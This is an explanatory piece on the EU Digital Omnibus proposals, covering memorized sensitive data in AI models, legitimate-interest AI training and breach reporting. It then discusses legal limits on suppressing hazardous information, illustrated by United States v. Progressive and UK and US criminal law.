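European lawmakers are now considering a compromise in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, announced its position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on October 21, 2026. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that this is only a negotiating position. Parliament still has to adopt its own, which Rudl (2026) expects in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

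The Council of the EU would tolerate small amounts of sensitive data, such as health information, that end up in a training set or model unintentionally. According to Cornelißen, a company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. An earlier draft, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), gave the example of memorized data that a company could remove only by re-engineering the model.

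If this proposal becomes law, a company whose model has memorized the patient's diagnosis could lawfully filter it out of the model's answers when removing it is too difficult. The rule is sensible for a hosted chatbot if the filter works in every language and on every product. A developer that publishes its model's weights would find it much harder to keep the diagnosis hidden, because anyone who downloads the weights also gets the data.

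The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* welcomes the aim of an exception for leftover sensitive data but asks for several improvements. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, are much more worried about a plan to narrow the definition of personal data, and they "strongly urge" lawmakers to reject it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council has kept the existing definition but would add new rules on data stripped of names and other direct identifiers.

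The Council would also let companies use personal data to develop or run AI without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". The privacy group noyb objects in *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* that this would let companies' profits override people's rights almost automatically, but Cornelißen thinks companies would still have to weigh their interest against that of the people concerned. People would keep a right to object, but someone who objects after a model has trained on their data faces the same technical obstacles to getting that data removed.

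The Council's text would also loosen the rules on reporting data breaches. Organisations must currently report a breach to the authority within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. Under the Council's text, they would have 96 hours and would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. This would spare authorities many trivial reports, but it would also leave more of the initial judgment about risk to the organisation responsible for the leak.

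### Why hazardous information has no equivalent

The right to erasure generally doesn't cover instructions for making a weapon, because it belongs to the person whom the data describes, and such instructions usually describe no one. The people whom the instructions endanger don't yet know that they are at risk, so they could hardly ask a court for an injunction against a particular reader. A government can go to court on the public's behalf, but speech has strong legal protection, particularly in the United States, and someone else may publish the same instructions.

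The US government faced both problems in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act made the material secret even though the writer, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents. The magazine replied that he had worked from public sources and interviews.

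In March 1979, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction that stopped publication while the case continued. The judge's reasoning closely resembled the argument from irreversibility. A mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously damage its freedom of speech, but one against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Preliminary injunctions are normally temporary, and the judge could have lifted this one later.

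The order bound the magazine but not others interested in the subject. During the case, a researcher found a classified report on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, where staff had put it by mistake. The government removed the report, but the researcher had already read it. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same kind of information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article that November.

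The injunction delayed Morland's article for about six months. It might have achieved more if he had been the only person able to write it. When several people can work out the same information from public sources, a court has to find and restrain each of them, and the lawsuit encourages others to try. A company's chatbot makes this worse if it will give the same answer to anyone who asks. A judge can order the company to stop providing the answer, but that only partly solves the problem.

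*PJS* is little help with weapon instructions. Stopping a second newspaper story about someone's sex life is worthwhile even when the first is still online, because the person can be hurt again. But another copy of weapon instructions adds danger mainly if it reaches someone who could not easily have found the first.

Criminal law comes closest to filling the gap. In Britain, it is an offence to collect or possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, so the police may be able to seize a saved chatbot answer before its owner uses it. US federal law is narrower and forbids teaching someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction only if the teacher intends the knowledge to be used for a violent crime, or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. Either law helps only if the police find out about the answer.
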